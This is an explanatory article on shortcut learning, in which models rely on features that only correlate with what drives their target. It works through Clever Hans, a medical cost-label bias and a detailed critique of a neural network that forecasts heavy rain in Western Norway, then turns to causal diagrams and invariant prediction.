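# Shortcut learning through correlated proxies: how to tell whether a model uses a stand-in for what drives its target

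## What it means for a model to rely on a proxy

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learned model predicts well by responding to something that merely accompanies what it should be predicting. A common example is an image classifier that labels a picture "cow" when it detects grass. It works when the cows stand in fields but fails on a cow on a beach. Psychologists who study animals call the same failure unintended cue learning, and machine-learning researchers have used several names for it, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. The failure is hard to notice because the model scores well until conditions change, and by then somebody may be acting on its forecast or diagnosis.

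The *target* is the quantity a model learns to predict, such as whether it will rain heavily tomorrow or whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. A *driver* is a quantity that causes the target. A *proxy* is a feature that correlates with the target in the training data but causes it only partly or not at all. Often the correlation comes from a *confounder*, a common cause of the feature and the target. For example, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and the number of people at the beach, so ice cream sales correlate with drownings without causing them.

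### What training rewards

In supervised training a developer collects *n* examples, each an input *x* paired with the right answer *y*, and chooses a model *f* with a large number of adjustable weights *θ*. Training then nudges the weights, over and over, so as to lower the average error on the examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ( f_θ(x_i), y_i )

Here the loss, ℓ, is a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the right answer. For a rain forecaster, *x* might be a weather chart and *y* might be 1 on days with heavy rain and 0 on other days. The formula contains inputs, answers and the gap between prediction and answer, but no term for what caused the answer.

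Suppose the target equals a driver *d*, and a proxy *p* equals *d* in every training example. A model that predicts *a·d + b·p* then has zero training error if *a + b = 1*. It can rely only on the driver (*a = 1, b = 0*), only on the proxy (*a = 0, b = 1*), or on any of infinitely many combinations in between. Further training on the same examples cannot distinguish between these solutions.

Now suppose that in use *p* varies independently of *d*, both with mean zero and variance σ². The model's error is then *b*(*p* − *d*), and its mean square is 2*b*²σ². A model that put all its weight on the driver still makes no error. A model that put all its weight on the proxy has a mean squared error of 2σ², twice that of always answering zero. A model that split its weight equally has a mean squared error of σ²/2, so the damage depends on how heavily the model relies on the proxy.

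Real correlations are rarely perfect, and one might hope that the exceptions in the training data would tip the balance towards the driver. They do, if the driver is there in the inputs and cleanly measured. Often it isn't. When the model receives only a noisy reading of the driver, or no reading at all, the lowest average error goes to a model that puts some weight on the proxy. In that situation the objective pays for the proxy outright. (Which of several equally good solutions training actually settles on is a separate matter, and depends on the network's design and on how easy each feature is to learn.)

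### Shortcuts, and how decision rules nest

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the standard tests for a task but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. A decision rule is the relation between input and output that the trained model implements, so a shortcut differs from a proxy, which is a feature. A model can rely slightly on a proxy and still perform well when conditions change, in which case it has no shortcut in this sense.

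The same paper uses the toy problem of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons to show where shortcuts fit among other rules. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. The possible rules form nested sets, with each row below contained in the one above it.

| Set of rules | What a rule must do to belong | Example with stars and moons |
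|---|---|---|
| All rules | Nothing | Answer "star" whenever any pixel is white |
| Rules that fit the training set | Get the training pictures right | Memorise each training picture |
| Rules that also pass a test set from the same source | Get new pictures right when they come from the same process | Go by location, by the number of white pixels, or by shape |
| Rules that also hold under changed conditions | Get pictures right when location and size vary freely | Go by shape |

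Shortcuts are the rules in the third set that fall outside the fourth. Geirhos and colleagues trained a plain three-layer network on these pictures, and it did very well on new pictures of the same kind. Its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where location was no longer correlated with the category. The network had learned to tell stars from moons by their location instead of their appearance.

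Membership of the innermost set depends on what somebody wants. Nothing in the training pictures shows that shape is the right basis and location the wrong one. Geirhos and colleagues make this point and describe the intended rule as "in the eye of the beholder". Membership also depends on which conditions change. Changing the size of the shapes breaks the pixel-counting rule but not the location rule, while moving them does the opposite. Passing one such test rules out one shortcut, but the model may still rely on others.

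### Why an ordinary test set misses it

The usual check on a model is to shuffle the available data, train on one part and test on the rest. This detects memorising, since memorised answers don't help with new pictures, but it cannot detect the location rule because a random split leaves the same correlations in the training and test sets.

If two rules give different answers on a fraction δ of the cases that a source produces, their true accuracies on that source differ by at most δ. In the toy problem with stars and moons, location and shape never disagree, so δ is zero and adding more test pictures from the same source would not help tell the two rules apart. Geirhos and colleagues call it impossible to distinguish the rules by such tests, which is strictly right for the toy problem.

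In real data, a proxy rarely matches its target perfectly. Any large photo collection, for example, includes some cows on beaches. If they make up two per cent of the cows, a model that identifies cows by grass loses about two percentage points of accuracy on the cow pictures, which looks like ordinary error. The test set contains evidence of the shortcut, but it is easy to miss in the average unless someone scores the beach cows separately. Collecting more pictures from the same source doesn't change the proportion. A *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets afterwards, helps reveal the shortcut, whether a tester arranges the shift or it happens naturally.

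Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to recognise the hospital system, for instance from a metal token that a hospital's staff place on the scan. By combining this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital, it could make reasonably good guesses while learning little about pneumonia itself. The model would have appeared to work in every test on scans from the original hospitals.

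### The rats and the horse

Proxies misled experimenters studying animals long before they had neural networks. In a story that Geirhos and colleagues retell, rats that seemed to navigate a maze by fine differences in the colour of its walls were actually smelling the paint. Rats have poor colour vision, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. The story rests on a personal communication from the early 1990s, confirmed by email in 2019, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

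In the early 1900s, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited his horse, Clever Hans, in Germany. Hans answered sums and questions about dates and music by tapping a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and correctly found no trickery, as von Osten believed the horse's abilities were real. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1907), then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In each series, 90 to 100 per cent of Hans's responses were correct when the questioner knew the answer, compared with at most 10 per cent when the questioner did not.

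Next Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89 per cent of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only two (6 per cent) of the 35 in which he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could make Hans stop tapping at any number he chose by making the movement deliberately, and when questioners suppressed it, the answers went wrong.

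In the terms above, the head movement was the proxy, and a questioner who knew the answer both trained and tested the horse. Ten thousand more sums from von Osten would have made the horse look more reliable without revealing that it relied on the proxy.

An earlier set of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans got 72 per cent of those right, against 24 per cent of the 25 in which he certainly saw nothing. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as blind ones, which raises the blind score to about 53 per cent and leads to the conclusion that Hans did not need to see anybody. An experimenter who only partly removes a proxy can wrongly conclude that it never mattered, and anyone who tests a neural network can make the same mistake.

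### The storm question

Rain forecasting is a less clear-cut case. A cyclone here means an ordinary low-pressure storm of the middle latitudes, and a deep one has very low pressure at its centre. Deep cyclones often bring heavy rain, so a network that forecasts rain from pressure and wind charts can do fairly well by responding to depth. But where the rain falls depends on where the storm carries moist air. In *Explainable AI shows that a neural network learns extratropical cyclones as predictors*, Guillaume-Castel, Li and Sobolowski (2026) describe how this happens in Western Norway. Cyclones travel east across the Atlantic, and the moist air they carry runs into the Scandinavian mountains, rises and rains out. A very deep storm can leave that coast dry if its path bends away, while a weaker storm on the right path can soak it. The researchers say their own rain network may partly use a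 cyclone's strength as a proxy, although its trajectory matters too.

Unlike the position of a star in a picture, the depth of a low helps cause the outcome being forecast. A deeper low generally has stronger winds, which push more air up the mountainsides. A good forecaster would therefore respond to depth too, so showing that the network does so isn't enough to show that it relies on a proxy. The suspicion has to be that the forecast gives too much weight to depth and too little to the storm's path. The most useful cases for testing this are deep storms that go elsewhere and shallow ones that arrive.

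Attribution and ablation can help investigate whether a model relies on a proxy. Attribution divides the model's output for a single case among its inputs, giving each a score. Analysts can draw these scores over a photograph or weather chart as a relevance map. Ablation removes or neutralises an input, as Pfungst did with blinders, or a feature inside the network, and measures how the output or error changes.

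### When the proxy is the label

So far the proxy has been one of the inputs. The target *y* can also be a proxy, when the developer cannot measure what matters and trains the model to predict a stand-in for it.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients with complex health needs for a programme of extra care. Because need is hard to measure and insurance claims are easy to get, the developers trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. It was a sound predictor of costs. Black and White patients with the same risk score went on to have roughly the same costs, with $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients at the median score.

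But at the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients. This gap came from using spending as the label. For the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year, which Obermeyer and colleagues attributed to barriers to getting care and to how the health system treats Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated their illness. The developers had already left race out of the inputs, but this did not prevent the problem.

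The researchers then trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. Yet the models' predictions correlated highly with one another, and each model predicted the others' labels reasonably well, so the usual measures of accuracy made the choice of label seem unimportant.

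Proxy labels and proxy inputs call for different checks. The cost algorithm failed without any distribution shift, on the very population its developers built it for. Attribution and ablation would have been little use, because a model that responds to exactly the right drivers of cost still ranks patients by cost. Comparing the scores with a separate measure of health exposed the fault. Before testing any inputs, it therefore helps to ask whether a model that predicted the label perfectly would be good enough. For the rain forecaster it would be, or nearly, but a perfect forecast of medical spending would still pass over sick people on whom little money is spent.

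## The storm-intensity case: predicting heavy rain in Western Norway

Guillaume-Castel and colleagues built a neural network to forecast heavy rain in Western Norway so that they could check whether its predictions depend on the main cause meteorologists already know. This rain suits the test because North Atlantic cyclones bring most of it. The main result of their June 2026 preprint is that the network does respond to cyclones. It is much less clear whether the network gives the right weight to their depth and path.

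### The task and the network

A day counts as a heavy-rain day if the average rainfall over three counties (Vestland, Rogaland, and Møre og Romsdal) exceeds 23.2 mm. This threshold is the same in every season. It is the 95th percentile of all days, so about 18 days a year exceed it. The network takes the weather on one day and outputs seven probabilities of heavy rain, one for that day and one for each of the next six.

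The inputs are three maps, one each for sea-level pressure, eastward wind and northward wind. The winds are measured at the height where the pressure is 850 hPa (hectopascals), roughly 1.5 km up. The inputs don't include moisture. Each map is a grid of 128 by 128 cells, with each cell about 117 km wide. The maps and the rainfall data come from ERA5, a *reanalysis*, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model.

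The network receives only one day's maps at a time. The pressure map shows a storm's depth but not its future path, so the network has to infer the path from the winds and pressures around the storm. That alone makes it reasonable to suspect that the network relies on depth.

The researchers trained the network on data from 1979–2008, tuned its settings on 2009–2016 and kept 2017–2024 for the final test. Splitting by years keeps neighbouring days, which have nearly the same weather, from ending up in different sets. It doesn't stop the network from relying on a proxy, since deep storms presumably go with rain in all three periods.

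They scored the network by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of heavy-rain days that get an alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the curve summarizes this trade-off in one number, which is 1 for a perfect classifier.

The network scored 0.60 for rain on the same day, 0.15 three days ahead and 0.11 six days ahead. A baseline that always gives the long-run frequency of heavy rain (climatology) scored 0.05, and one that predicts today's heavy rain will recur scored slightly above 0.1 at one day and around 0.06 after that. The network beat both at every range, but its forecasts several days ahead were weak. The 0.60 does not measure forecasting in the usual sense, because the rain fell on the same day as the maps.

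### Matching relevance to cyclones

The researchers then asked which parts of the maps the predictions depended on. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the input cells. They applied it to all 840 heavy-rain days between 1979 and 2024, at each of the seven lead times, which gave 5,880 relevance maps. They rescaled each map so that its positive relevance added up to 100 per cent, then compared it with a catalogue of tracked cyclones:

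1. Keep every cell that holds more than 0.1 per cent of the relevance, about 16 times what it would hold if the relevance were spread evenly. Adjoining cells form a patch.
2. Mark the centres of all the cyclones on that day's map, 17 on average. A patch matches a cyclone if any of its cells lies within 500 km of the centre.
3. If a large patch spans several cyclones, split it. If a piece still has more than one candidate, choose the cyclone whose 500 km circle overlaps it most. Join pieces that match the same cyclone.
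4. Discard any patch with less than 10 per cent of the total relevance.
5. Assign the prediction to the cyclone with the strongest patch. If no patch is left, or none is near a cyclone, the prediction has no match.

In *A convolutional network learns about the North Atlantic storm track*, a conference abstract on the same project, Guillaume-Castel, Sobolowski and Li (2026) report that one to three patches dominate more than 90 per cent of predictions. They count the network as "using" a cyclone if the cyclone overlaps a patch.

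The matching rule is generous, and the preprint doesn't report how often a randomly placed patch would match, but we can estimate it roughly. Seventeen circles of 500 km radius cover about 6 per cent of a map that is 15,000 km on each side. But a patch matches if even one of its cells is inside a circle, so a round patch 1,000 km across matches whenever its centre is within 1,000 km of a cyclone. Circles of that radius cover up to 24 per cent of the map. A randomly placed patch would therefore match perhaps a fifth of the time, and more often along the storm track, where cyclones are closer together. A match rate of 93 per cent is far above that, but a rate of 30 per cent may not be.

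### Where the matched cyclones were

The match rate was highest for same-day rain and fell as the lead time grew. The cyclone counts below are approximate and are out of 840 predictions at each lead time.

| Days before the rain | Predictions with a match | Where the matched cyclones were |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | Europe, mostly just off Norway (650); East Atlantic, near Iceland (150) |
| 1 | 86% | East Atlantic (up to 450); Europe (250) |
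| 2 | 72% | Mainly East Atlantic (up to 450); Europe (50) |
| 3 | 54% | Mainly East Atlantic and Europe; West Atlantic at its peak |
| 4 to 6 | 37%, 30% and 34% | Europe and East Atlantic (100 each); West Atlantic (50) |

The rate should fall if the network works properly, because many of the storms that bring the rain form only a few days earlier. When the researchers traced the same-day cyclones back in time, the number that already existed fell in much the same way as the number of matches. The matched cyclones also shift westwards over the first few days of lead time, back along the route that storms take to Norway.

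The best evidence for the network is that matches in the Pacific, Asia and the tropics were negligible at every lead time. The North Pacific has its own track of deep storms, so a network that responded to deep lows anywhere should have produced many matches there. The Norwegian network clearly uses location to some extent.

The matches in the European sector fit less well, because their number falls to about 50 at two days before the rain, then rises again to about 100 at four or more days before it. A storm near Norway four days before the rain will usually have moved on by the time the rain arrives. Some of these matches may be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the network may also respond to cyclones dynamically related to the one that brings the rain.

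That is plausible, because storms often come in a series. Azad and Sorteberg (2017), in *Extreme daily precipitation in coastal western Norway*, found that the typical pressure pattern on the most extreme rain days includes a series of lows east of Iceland and over the Norwegian Sea. But if the network responds to an earlier storm in the series, it may be relying on another proxy, because the earlier storm is a sign of a stormy spell and need not cause the later rain.

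### How deep they were

The matched cyclones were much deeper than average. Their median central pressure was 969 hPa, against 997 hPa for all tracked cyclones, and 90 per cent had central pressures between 945 and 991 hPa. Deeper cyclones on the maps were also more likely to match a prediction. In the preprint's bar chart, the chance of a match rises from 2 per cent for lows of 990–1,000 hPa to 91 per cent for lows of 920–930 hPa.

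The text gives a value of about 18 per cent for cyclones between 960 and 970 hPa, but what appears to be the matching bar in the chart is labelled 27 per cent. The next bar, for 970–980 hPa, is labelled 15 per cent, and no bar is labelled 18. The trend is the same with either value, but it is best to mention the discrepancy when quoting the 18 per cent figure.

Guillaume-Castel and colleagues call the link with depth physically plausible and reassuring, but they caution that the network "may partially rely on cyclone strength as a proxy for heavy precipitation potential". They do not test this possibility, so the preprint does not show that the network learned a shortcut.

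It does not rule one out either, although the lead author, Guillaume-Castel, says in the University of Bergen interview *Can AI models be trusted to predict heavy rainfall?* that the results show neural networks can make predictions "for the right physical reasons". The preprint's limitations section is more cautious. It describes the result as a statistical alignment between relevance and cyclones, and says that the method does not identify causal links.

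The gap of 28 hPa between the medians is also hard to interpret, because the comparison group is every tracked cyclone in the domain. That includes lows over the Mediterranean, North Africa and Asia, which are generally shallower than those near Iceland. If a network ignored depth and responded to any low off the Norwegian coast, its matched cyclones would still be deeper than the comparison group because of where they were.

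In the public review of the preprint by Guillaume-Castel and colleagues, an anonymous referee made a related point and suggested repeating the depth analysis for cyclones close to western Norway, which would be a fairer comparison. If deep lows near the coast still matched far more often than shallow lows in the same area, geography could no longer explain the pattern.

### Only days with heavy rain

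A more serious problem is that all 5,880 relevance maps are from days with heavy rain. Suppose one network predicts rain when a storm is on course for Western Norway, and another predicts rain whenever there is a deep low in the right part of the Atlantic. On most heavy-rain days the storm was both deep and on course, so both networks would respond to the same cyclone in the same place, and both could get a match rate of 93 per cent.

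They would differ on days when a deep low turned away and the coast stayed dry, but the researchers left those days out. Leaving them out also limits the evidence from the storm track. A network could produce the whole westward shift in the table by learning that deep lows near Iceland are often followed by rain in Norway a day later, even if it couldn't tell which of those lows would turn away.

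The same referee wrote in a report of 13 August 2026 that this choice did not make sense and that the researchers had not explained it. The referee also asked whether the network gives false alarms when a cyclone passes without extreme rain, and wanted the results split into correct alarms, false alarms, misses and days when it correctly gave no alarm. This is the most useful request in the review, because if the false alarms cluster on deep storms that went elsewhere, the network probably gives depth too much weight.

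The analysis also mixes correct predictions with misses. It includes every heavy-rain day, whatever probability the network gave it, because a cyclone can raise the probability without raising it above the alarm threshold. That is reasonable, but the rescaling gives every map the same total relevance, so a map for an output of 5 per cent counts as much as one for an output of 95 per cent. When the preprint describes a prediction as associated with a cyclone, the network may therefore have predicted a dry day. The referee found this wording confusing too, and asked whether predictions that match a cyclone are more often correct.

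That question matters most at long lead times. There were more matches than surviving storms from the same-day analysis, which the researchers call a slight excess and the referee calls a relatively large gap. The referee wondered whether the network was predicting correctly from other cyclones or the matches were a coincidence. The score at six days was only 0.11, so coincidence is plausible.

Most of the 840 events also come from the network's training years, which make up 30 of the 46. Those 30 years contain roughly 550 heavy-rain days, while a single layer of the network has over a million weights. The researchers took standard precautions against memorising, but relevance may still look different on training days than on new ones. A separate match rate for 2017–2024 would show whether this matters.

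The preprint's main illustration has the same weakness, because the event it shows is in the training data. It follows one low across the Atlantic before heavy rain on 14 August 2005. The relevance is concentrated around the storm's track, and the network's outputs are 84 to 88 per cent from six to three days ahead. These percentages are also inflated, because training gave heavy-rain days 19 times the weight of other days to make up for their rarity. With that weighting, an output of 84 per cent from an ideal network would correspond to a real chance of only about 22 per cent.

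The other referee, who reported on 2 August, found the work highly interesting but had strong concerns about its framing. The referee thought one regional case with a simple network was not enough both to introduce a new method and to support general claims about AI, and advised the researchers either to present the paper as a study of Norwegian rain or to add a second case. The researchers posted replies to both referees on 25 September 2026, and the paper remains a preprint.

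### Larger anomalies, larger scores

Deep storms might also receive more relevance merely because the numbers on the map are larger there, but the researchers did not test this.

Before giving the pressures to the network, the researchers subtracted each cell's average over the training years, which leaves an *anomaly*, the departure from normal at that place. They then divided all the anomalies on a map by a single standard deviation for the whole map. Using a separate standard deviation for each cell would have shrunk the large swings along the storm track, which they wanted the network to pick up.

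Now take the simplest possible model, one that multiplies each anomaly *x_i* by a weight *w_i* and adds up the results:

score = Σ w_i · x_i

The natural attribution for cell *i* is its own term, *w_i · x_i*. Suppose one low is 40 hPa below normal, another is 20 hPa below, and the model gives both places the same weight. The deeper low then gets twice the relevance. It also gets the match, because each prediction is matched to the cyclone with the strongest patch. Over thousands of maps, the chance of a match would rise steeply with depth, even though the model weights every hectopascal equally. The 0.1 per cent threshold could add to the effect, since a deeper low tends to have more cells above the threshold.

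The relevance scores would be correct in this example, because the deeper low did contribute more to the score. But the same pattern would appear in almost any network that uses pressure, including an excellent one, so a rising curve is poor evidence that the network gives depth too much weight.

We don't know how far this applies to the Norwegian network, because the network is not linear and the version of relevance propagation that the researchers used passes only positive contributions back through some of its layers. A simple check would be to divide each storm's relevance by the size of its anomaly. If the ratio were about the same for deep and shallow storms in the same region, the size of the anomalies would be enough to explain the curve. A stronger check would be to change a storm's depth or path on the input maps and see how the prediction changes.

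### The missing moisture

How much weight a model should give to a cyclone's depth depends partly on how depth relates to rainfall. Field and Wood (2007), in *Precipitation and Cloud Structure in Midlatitude Cyclones*, used satellite observations of about 1,500 cyclones over four ocean regions. According to the summary by Sinclair and Catto (2023) in *The relationship between extra-tropical cyclone intensity and precipitation*, rain increased with both the strength of a cyclone's winds and the available moisture, but the cyclones with the lowest central pressure did not produce the most rain, even though they had the strongest winds.

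Sinclair and Catto also simulated cyclones on a planet covered by ocean. Cyclones that spun faster generally rained more, but the link was weak for high-latitude storms with little moisture. The simulated planet has no mountains, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a coast where mountains force the rain out. Sinclair and Catto also cite Booth and colleagues, who found that in more than 70 per cent of storms the rain peaked before the storm reached its greatest strength. A cyclone's depth is a rough guide to how much rain it will produce, and is less reliable for predicting how much will fall on a particular coast.

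The evidence suggests that moisture drives heavy rain on that coast. Azad and Sorteberg studied the 58 most extreme rain days on Norway's west coast since 1900 and linked 55 of them to *atmospheric rivers*, which are long, narrow plumes of very moist air. In *Characterization of the atmospheric environment during extreme precipitation events*, Michel, Sorteberg and colleagues found the same link for 78.5 per cent of extreme rain days in southwestern Norway between 1979 and 2018. The share was 59 per cent on the coast further north and about 40 per cent inland.

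The researchers gave the Norwegian network no moisture map, so it could not respond to moisture directly. It did have data on wind, which is part of the driver because moisture transport is the amount of moisture in the air multiplied by the wind. When the researchers averaged the relevance maps around the matched cyclones, the relevance for wind was concentrated about 500 km from the centre, mostly ahead of the storm and to its right, where winds are often strongest. This pattern might come from a network that tracked the flow of air towards the coast, or from one that used strong winds as another measure of the storm's strength.

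If the Norwegian network does rely on depth, this may be largely because its inputs include only part of what drives heavy rain. The researchers note that inputs such as water vapour transport might be better for studying other aspects of heavy rain.

Matching relevance to cyclones can also miss cases where the network relies on a different but meaningful weather pattern. Azad and Sorteberg found that the main large-scale sign of extreme rain on the west coast was persistent high pressure over central Europe, up to ten days before the event. The catalogue that Guillaume-Castel and colleagues used contains only lows. If the network responded to the high over central Europe, the prediction would usually be counted as unmatched, or it might match an unrelated low within 500 km. Roughly two-thirds of the predictions made four to six days ahead had no match. Some of them may depend on that high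 and others on nothing meaningful, but we can't distinguish them by the match rate.

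## Deciding when reliance on a correlated feature is a fault

Even if the Norwegian rain network is proved to rely on the depth of storms, it could still be a good network, because a good forecaster would use depth too. How much it should rely on depth depends on why depth is correlated with rain, and on whether that reason still applies where and when people use the forecasts.

### Drawing the causal diagram

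The usual way to set this out, before testing anything, is a causal diagram. It has a node for each quantity, including important ones that nobody measured, and an arrow from A to B wherever A directly causes B. An arrow belongs there if changing A by hand, while leaving everything else alone, would change B.

When the target is a label, the direction of the causal arrow between image and label can be surprising. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label would have been different if the image had been edited beforehand. A dermatologist who labels a mole "suspicious" by looking at its image might label an edited image differently, so the image causes the label. A biopsy result would stay the same, because the laboratory examines the tissue. Here the disease causes the mole's appearance, and a model that predicts the biopsy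 result from the image is predicting a cause from its effect.

A feature F can correlate with a target Y in four ways:

| How the correlation arises | Diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F is a partial cause of Y | F → Y | A deep storm has strong winds, which push moist air up the mountains |
| A confounder C causes both | F ← C → Y | Doctors give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to very sick patients, so the drugs correlate with deaths |
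| F is an effect of Y | Y → F | Skin cancer changes the appearance of a mole |
| F and Y both affect whether a case gets into the data | F → S ← Y | A hospital's records cover only people who have pneumonia or a broken leg |

A partial cause is usually the safest of these to rely on because its mechanism tends to be the same elsewhere, though the size of its effect can vary. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives the example of small school classes, which may improve teaching outcomes in Tennessee but do much less in California. Likewise, a deep storm would also have strong winds off a flat coast, but no mountains to force the rain out.

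When a confounder produces the correlation, whether relying on the feature is a fault depends on what the confounder is. The vasopressor example comes from Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They expect the drugs to raise blood pressure in any hospital, but the drugs' correlation with deaths can shift with treatment policy. A hospital that gave them to less severely ill patients would presumably see a weaker correlation. By contrast, Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that tidal range correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, but the correlation is probably stable, and a model could predict tides reasonably well from night-time light.

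An effect of the target can be a good predictor, but the probability it implies depends on how common the target is. Suppose a symptom appears in 80 per cent of people with a disease and 10 per cent of people without it. Someone with the symptom has a 67 per cent chance of having the disease if 20 per cent of the population has it, but only a 14 per cent chance if 2 per cent does. The symptom still makes the disease more likely in both populations, and a developer who knows how common the disease is in the new population can correct the probabilities.

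The effects of a target can also look different in different populations. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified diagram of skin cancer in which one symptom differs between populations with different skin tones and another may not. If the second symptom is the same in both populations, a model that uses it can predict better than one restricted to the causes of the disease.

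Correlations due to selection are the least likely to last. Suppose pneumonia and broken legs are unrelated in a town, and a tenth of the people have each. In records that cover only people with at least one of the two, everybody without a broken leg has pneumonia, compared with a tenth of those with a broken leg. A model trained on these records could learn to treat a broken leg as a sign of healthy lungs, which would be useless for screening the whole town. Castro and colleagues describe a real source of such bias. Doctors refer patients for a biopsy only if a mole already looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels doesn't represent moles in general.

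You can check a whole diagram by adding a node E for the *environment* (the place or time), with an arrow to everything that will differ between training and use, and then following each route from E to the target. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) sets out the standard rules. Including B among the model's inputs blocks the route if B is in the middle of a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), but opens it if B is a collider (A → B ← C). If the inputs block every route from E to the target, the target has the same relation to the inputs in every environment.

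Suppose a proxy P shares a confounder C with the driver D, and P changes between environments. The path from the environment E to the target Y is then E → P ← C → D → Y. Using P opens this path, but also using D blocks it, so a model that measures D exactly can safely use P too. A model with only a noisy measurement of D leaves the path open.

### A linear example

How much this matters is easiest to see with numbers. Let D and P each have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation *r* = 0.8. The target is D plus some independent noise. The model sees P and an imperfect measurement of the driver, X = D + measurement noise, where the noise has variance *t* = 0.5. It predicts *a*X + *b*P. Apart from the target's own noise, which no model can predict, its mean squared error is

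(1 − a)² + a²t + b² − 2(1 − a)br

The weights that make this as small as possible are

a = (1 − r²) / (1 + t − r²) = 0.42

b = rt / (1 + t − r²) = 0.47

So the best model gives the proxy about as much weight as the measurement of the driver. Its error is 0.21. The best model that uses X alone has a weight of 1/(1 + *t*) = 0.67 and an error of *t*/(1 + *t*) = 0.33, so the proxy removes more than a third of the avoidable error. (Retraining on X alone is different from deleting P from the finished model, which matters for ablation.)

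Now suppose people use both models somewhere with the same variances but a different correlation *q* between D and P. The error of the model with the proxy becomes 0.64 − 0.54*q*, while the other model's error stays the same.

| Correlation in use | Error with the proxy | Error with X alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| −0.8 | 1.07 | 0.33 |

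The models with and without the proxy have equal error when the correlation is about 0.57. If the correlation vanishes, the model with the proxy has nearly twice the error of the model without it. If the correlation reverses, the model with the proxy does worse than a model that always predicts zero, which has an error of 1.

The error is linear in *q*, so only the average correlation across future uses matters. If the correlation will either stay at 0.8 or vanish, including the proxy lowers the expected error when the chance that it stays is above roughly 71 per cent. A developer who cares more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average would want a higher chance.

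In general, the break-even correlation is (*r*/2)(1 + *r*²/(1 + *t*)), which falls as the measurement of the driver gets worse. With no measurement at all, the best weight on P is 0.8, and using the proxy is better than ignoring it until the correlation drops below 0.4. With a perfect measurement (*t* = 0), the best weight on P is zero, as the diagram suggested. A proxy can therefore be the best predictor available, and relying on it is a fault only where the correlation will not hold.

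In the storm case, D is roughly the flow of moist air onto the coast, X is what the network can infer about that flow from the winds without a moisture map, and P is the storm's depth. Even with the best weights, the network will sometimes forecast heavy rain from a deep storm that turns away. A few such false alarms are weak evidence of a fault, since the same weight on depth may have improved the forecast on other days.

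The example gives a way to define "too much weight" from the existing data. With the best weights, the model's errors are uncorrelated with P. A rain forecaster that gives depth the right weight should therefore be right on average over all deep storms, both those that arrive and those that miss. If it forecasts more rain than falls over the whole group, it gives depth too much weight, even if conditions don't change.

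### Do models that use only causes generalise better?

If causes are the safest features, an obvious policy is to give the model nothing else. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, set out a theory that supports this. They assume that the target depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment *e*:

Y^e = g(X_S^e, ε^e)

Here S is the set of direct causes. The function *g* and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the causes, but the features may change in any way. The relation between the causes and the target then stays the same under any intervention on the other variables. This requires that the change of environment doesn't act on the target itself or on a hidden confounder. S must also include every direct cause, because the relation may change if one is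 missing.

Peters and colleagues use this property in reverse to find causes. They take data from several environments and test whether each subset of the features has the same relation to the target in every environment. They keep only the features that appear in every subset that passes. With high probability, those features are all causes. If the environments hardly differ, almost every subset passes, including the empty one, so the method identifies no causes.

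According to the theory, a model with the true causal weights also has the smallest possible worst-case prediction error when the features can shift without limit. That is a reason to prefer it under extreme shifts, but a model that uses more features can do much better under mild ones, as in the linear example.

Nastl and Hardt tested the policy on 16 prediction tasks, with tabular data on subjects such as income, voting and hospital readmission. They sorted each task's features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. For diabetes, they classed 4 of the 25 features as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A broader group of 17 "arguably causal" features added some that diabetes may also affect, such as obesity and exercise. They classed high blood pressure and high cholesterol as effects. They trained many kinds of model on each group of features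 and tested them on data from a new domain, such as a different racial group in the diabetes task.

In all 16 tasks, the models that used all the features were the most accurate in both the original domain and the new one, within the margin of error. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy in the new domain, except in one task where they simply predicted the more common answer. In the five tasks where some features were effects of the target, adding those effects to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain. Nastl and Hardt applied invariant causal prediction, a method from Peters and colleagues, to six tasks, and it found causes in only one.

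The comparison with the strictly causal features is rather lopsided. In two tasks based on intensive-care records, Nastl and Hardt classed only 5 of the 7,491 features as causal. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models often did little more than predict the more common answer. Models that learned so little provide little evidence about whether causal knowledge carries over.

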